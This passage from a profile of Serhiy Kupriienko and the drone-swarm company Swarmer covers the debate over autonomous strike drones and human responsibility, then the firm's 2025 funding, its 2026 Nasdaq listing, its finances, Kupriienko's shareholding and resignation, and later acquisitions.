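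That person may also be unable to stop the attack. An operator who can transmit once a minute may be too late, and under jamming may not get through at all. Kupriienko told DOU that drones which lose contact with the operator keep in touch with each other and carry on with the task. He presented this as a strength, and it is one against jamming, but it also means the attack can continue after the operator has lost the power to abort it. He has also acknowledged that a pilot can take over a single drone that malfunctions but nobody can take over 25 at once, so engineers have to plan for failures before the flight.

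He replies that responsibility stays with whoever assigns the task. In Kryzhanivska's account, he compares the kill box to the Grad, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The person who orders a Grad strike must also make sure there are no civilians in the area, and nobody can call the rockets back. He says drones work within priorities that people have set and have far less freedom to decide than a human pilot.

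The comparison is a good answer to the charge that nobody would be responsible. It is weaker on timing, because rockets land soon after launch, whereas drones may search for a long time before choosing what to hit. But a drone has a camera and can cancel its attack, which a rocket cannot. Whether that makes drones safer than artillery depends on how reliably the software recognises a reason to stop, and Swarmer has published no error rates that would show this.

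Kupriienko expects people to approve fewer individual attacks in future. He told Rutt that in a battle between two groups of a hundred drones, a person would be too slow to confirm each shot. He proposed a kill box in the air. A person would declare everything in a block of airspace hostile and answer for any unintended damage, and the drones would fight freely inside it. He argued that well-built AI would make fewer mistakes than people and could explain its decisions. He also argued that it would not shell a forest in anger because someone had fired from it, though this assumes that the software can tell who is in the forest.

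He also predicted that a soldier would be able to take a small drone from a backpack, tell it there was a tank 250 metres to the south, and release it with no further contact. By 2025 he was less willing to give dates and said it was hard to predict when AI would do all the work. In 2026 he told Kryzhanivska that Swarmer's goal was to replace all drone operators. He seems to have meant pilots, whom he had long wanted to turn into operators.

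## Investment, the Nasdaq listing and his resignation, 2025–2026

In September 2025 Swarmer announced that it had raised $15 million, at the time the largest publicly announced investment in a Ukrainian defence-technology company. Broadband Capital Investments, which was new to the Ukrainian defence sector, led the round. D3, which had backed Swarmer since 2023, invested again.

Kupriienko said in Scroll.media's *Swarmer Raises $15 Million* (2025) that he began preparing the deal in the spring, before deciding what kind of investment to seek. One option was a bridge round, a quick investment that keeps a company going until it can raise more. He thought he could have closed one in May. He chose a Series A instead, although he said it brought more obligations. In a Series A, investors usually buy a new class of shares at an agreed price and often ask for a board seat or a veto over major decisions.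 He did most of the work over the summer and later told Euromaidan Press that it had been "a long and difficult process".

Swarmer did not publish the valuation, which Forbes put at $35 million to $70 million, according to Euromaidan Press. If that range included the new money, the investors received between 21 and 43 percent of the company. Kupriienko would not tell Scroll.media whether he or Broadband had made the first approach. He also declined to say whether he was in contact with Eric Schmidt, who is linked to D3, because the subject was too sensitive.

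Kupriienko was more open about his plans for the money. He said most of it would go on getting the system to soldiers faster and in larger numbers, by fitting the software to more drones and delivering the equipment. Swarmer also planned to look for customers abroad, and its staff had already travelled to Japan, Britain, the United States and defence shows across Europe.

Kupriienko said Swarmer was also taking part in tests, in Ukraine and elsewhere, of civilian drones that would help firefighters and rescuers or monitor concerts and other large events. He argued that testing in Ukraine made even the civilian product sturdier, because air-raid alerts disrupt GPS and there may be jamming or enemy drones nearby. He named no civilian customer and said defence remained the main focus.

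### Two chief executives

In the same month, according to the prospectus, Kupriienko became global CEO and Fink became US CEO, reporting to him. The split suited a company with engineers and users in Ukraine and a parent company and lead investor in the United States.

After the listing, Fink did much of the talking to American shareholders. He provided the management commentary when Swarmer published its first quarterly results as a public company, on 13 May 2026. Although Kupriienko was still formally Fink's superior, the operator on that day's investor call introduced Fink first, then the chief financial officer, Brooks Ensign, and then Kupriienko (MarketBeat, 2026).

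### Erik Prince as chairman

In December 2025 Erik Prince agreed to become non-executive chairman of Swarmer's board. He would lead the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive, then Kupriienko, but would not run the business day to day.

Prince drew attention because he had founded Blackwater, the American private military company. In 2007 its guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. US juries convicted four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Prosecutors did not charge Prince over the shootings, and he sold the company in 2010. In August 2026 dev.ua still identified him only as the founder of Blackwater in a headline about one of Swarmer's deals.

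Prince's appointment was awkward for a company whose co-founder had talked of an "ethical Skynet" and promised that a person would approve every attack. He was unlikely to reassure the investors who had turned Kupriienko down on moral grounds. But Prince knew the American military market, where Swarmer had few customers and hoped to find more.

### The listing

Swarmer listed on Nasdaq in March 2026, selling 3.45 million shares at $5 each and raising about $17.3 million before costs. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives proceeds of $16.0 million to $17.3 million after the underwriters' costs, but the upper figure is the total before those costs, so the company probably received closer to $16 million.

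Swarmer's prospectus describes an ordinary public offering, in which the company sold new shares to investors. *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics* (Smith and Lunden, 2026) instead reported that Swarmer went public through a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money first and then merges with a private business.

The price rose about 520 percent on the first day, to roughly $31. On 9 June it stood at $60.32, twelve times the offer price. Swarmer gained almost nothing directly from the rise because it had sold its shares at the offer price. At $31 the same shares would have brought in about $107 million. Investors favoured defence technology during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Swarmer could advertise more than 100,000 combat missions. The offering was also small, and with few shares available to trade, a modest number of buyers could raise the price sharply.

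Swarmer then arranged an equity line, which let it benefit from the higher share price. Under such a line, an investor agrees to buy new shares in instalments at prices tied to the market, and can then resell them to the public. Quartr lists a registration filing for up to $181 million through an equity line. The company probably based that figure on three million shares at the 9 June price, which would have been worth almost exactly that much. The sum was not guaranteed, because each instalment would bring in less if the share price fell.

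By 10 August Swarmer had drawn $26.8 million from the line, more than it had raised in the public offering. It issued far fewer shares for that money than it would have at $5 each. Each new share still reduced existing shareholders' portion of the company, although management did not expect significant dilution, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary of a June 2026 letter to shareholders.

### One customer and very little revenue

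Swarmer's business was tiny and, two years after the first combat flights, still depended on one buyer. According to the prospectus, Smart Machinery Solutions supplied nearly all of the company's revenue in 2024 and 2025.

Swarmer's revenue was $20,325 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $110,704 a year earlier (Swarmer, 2026). Second-quarter revenue was $216,413, up from $138,206 in the same quarter of 2025, according to Quartr. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 5 percent lower than in the first half of 2025.

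| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $138,206 | $216,413 |
| Operating expenses | $854,847 | $7.5 million |
| Net loss | $1.6 million | $7.3 million |

Costs grew much faster than sales as Swarmer hired people, spent more on research and took on the legal and accounting work of a listed company. It also paid staff partly in shares and options, which count as an expense but use no cash. The company had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June and raised another $17.9 million from the equity line in the following weeks. Management expected its resources to last at least twelve months. At this stage Swarmer relied mainly on selling shares for funding, so a fall in the share price threatened it more than a quarter of weak revenue.

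Management hoped that trials would lead to orders. Smith and Lunden reported that Swarmer had signed licences and other agreements potentially worth millions of dollars. But according to Quiver Quantitative's summary of the June letter, it was uncertain how many pilot programmes and memoranda of understanding would become binding contracts. Such memoranda usually don't oblige either party to buy anything. The summary also listed the risk that demand in Ukraine would change sharply once the war ended. Kupriienko's plan to expand abroad addressed that risk, but revenue in early 2026 was still far too small to show that the plan had worked.

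### How large his stake was

According to the prospectus, Kupriienko's stake on 1 June 2026 was 25.9 percent. He held it as options, which give the right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. He did not yet own those shares and could not vote them.

The percentage follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's "beneficial ownership" rule, which treats people as owning any shares they could acquire within 60 days, in this case by the end of July. The company adds those shares to both the person's holding and the total number of shares, but only when calculating that person's percentage.

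Suppose a company has issued 1,000 shares and its founder owns none of them but has options to buy 350 more. The founder's stake is 350 divided by 1,350, or 25.9 percent. An investor with 100 shares has 10 percent, because the company leaves the founder's options out of that calculation and divides by 1,000. Percentages calculated this way can add up to more than 100.

The 25.9 percent figure included options that Kupriienko had not exercised, so he owned less than a quarter of Swarmer's issued shares in June. He would have owned about a quarter if he had exercised all of those options and nobody else had exercised theirs. Each sale under the equity line would then have reduced his percentage by adding to the total number of shares. The figure excluded options that he could not exercise until August or later.

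### From reorganisation to resignation

On 24 July 2026 Swarmer announced a management reorganisation. Pulse 2.0's *Swarmer Promotes Garrett Kasper To Chief Communications Officer And Launches Innovation Division* reported that Kupriienko would remain global CEO and lead Swarmer Labs, a new division for research on AI and autonomous systems for the battlefield.

Fink would remain US CEO and president and take over human resources, finance and operations. He had reported to Kupriienko since September 2025 but would now report directly to the board. Kupriienko would keep the senior title but have much less of the company to run. Phillip Wagenheim, the vice chairman, explained the reorganisation as a balance between "short-term delivery" and "long-term innovation", with Fink apparently responsible for the first and Kupriienko for the second.

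The arrangement ended after two days, when Kupriienko resigned as global CEO with immediate effect on Sunday 26 July, according to dev.ua's *Swarmer co-founder Serhiy Kuprienko has stepped down as CEO*, a report on the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. He gave up the same post at a subsidiary, Autonomous Robotics Systems LLC, but stayed on the parent company's board. Swarmer did not plan to appoint another global CEO.

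dev.ua's account of the filing includes no reason for the resignation, and Smith and Lunden do not give one either. US rules require a listed company to report the departure of its chief executive within four business days, but not to explain it. They are stricter about directors. If a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company, the company has to describe the disagreement. Kupriienko remained a director, so Swarmer had no such duty.

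Press accounts differ on Fink's title after the changes. According to dev.ua, he became the company's chief executive. Pulse 2.0 and, in September, Smith and Lunden call him US CEO and president, the titles he already had. The difference matters little in practice, because the global post was vacant and no executive ranked above him.

On 9 August, two weeks after resigning, Kupriienko exercised options on almost 4 million shares, buying them at a price fixed in advance. The shares gave him votes, which his options had not. At the 13 August closing price of $42.99, reported in FinancialContent's *Swarmer, Inc* (2026), 4 million shares were worth about $172 million. His gain on paper was smaller because he had to pay for the shares, and dev.ua does not give the price he paid or mention any sale.

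By then the share price had fallen 29 percent since 9 June, though it was still more than eight times the public offering price. The fall is hard to attribute to his departure. Smith and Lunden wrote that the shares had been on a "rollercoaster" since the listing, and Swarmer's results had fallen short of analysts' expectations in each of its first two quarters as a public company.

### The company after he left

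Smith and Lunden reported that Kupriienko had no executive role at Swarmer as of September 2026. He was presumably no longer leading Swarmer Labs either. He was due to remain on the board until 2029, which let him question management and vote on major decisions.

In August Swarmer announced it would take a 20 percent stake in Vectus Air Defense Systems, a new company founded by Prince, who was on both sides of the deal. In September it agreed to pay up to $224 million in cash and shares for Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines. Part of the price depended on Ratel's results.

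Ratel had about 300 employees to Swarmer's 200, so the purchase would turn a software company into one that mostly builds machines. In November Swarmer (2026) said that the deal was still pending and that it intended to sell complete systems directly to customers. In 2024 Kupriienko had planned to supply only one part of other companies' systems. A manufacturer that competes with Ratel may now hesitate to install Swarmer's software, since it would be paying a rival and relying on that rival for a crucial component.

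The new direction began before his resignation. In May, when he was still global CEO, Swarmer told investors that it was working with XDrone, NORDA Dynamics and Karadag Technologies on a complete kit for intercepting enemy drones. In June Prince set out a plan to buy or partner with companies that had combat-proven products. He argued that Swarmer could offer them capital and foreign customers, so that they would depend less on Ukraine.

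Kupriienko may still have a say in how far the company goes in this direction, because Swarmer's shareholders must approve the Ratel purchase. If he has kept the shares he acquired in August, he will be one of the largest shareholders.
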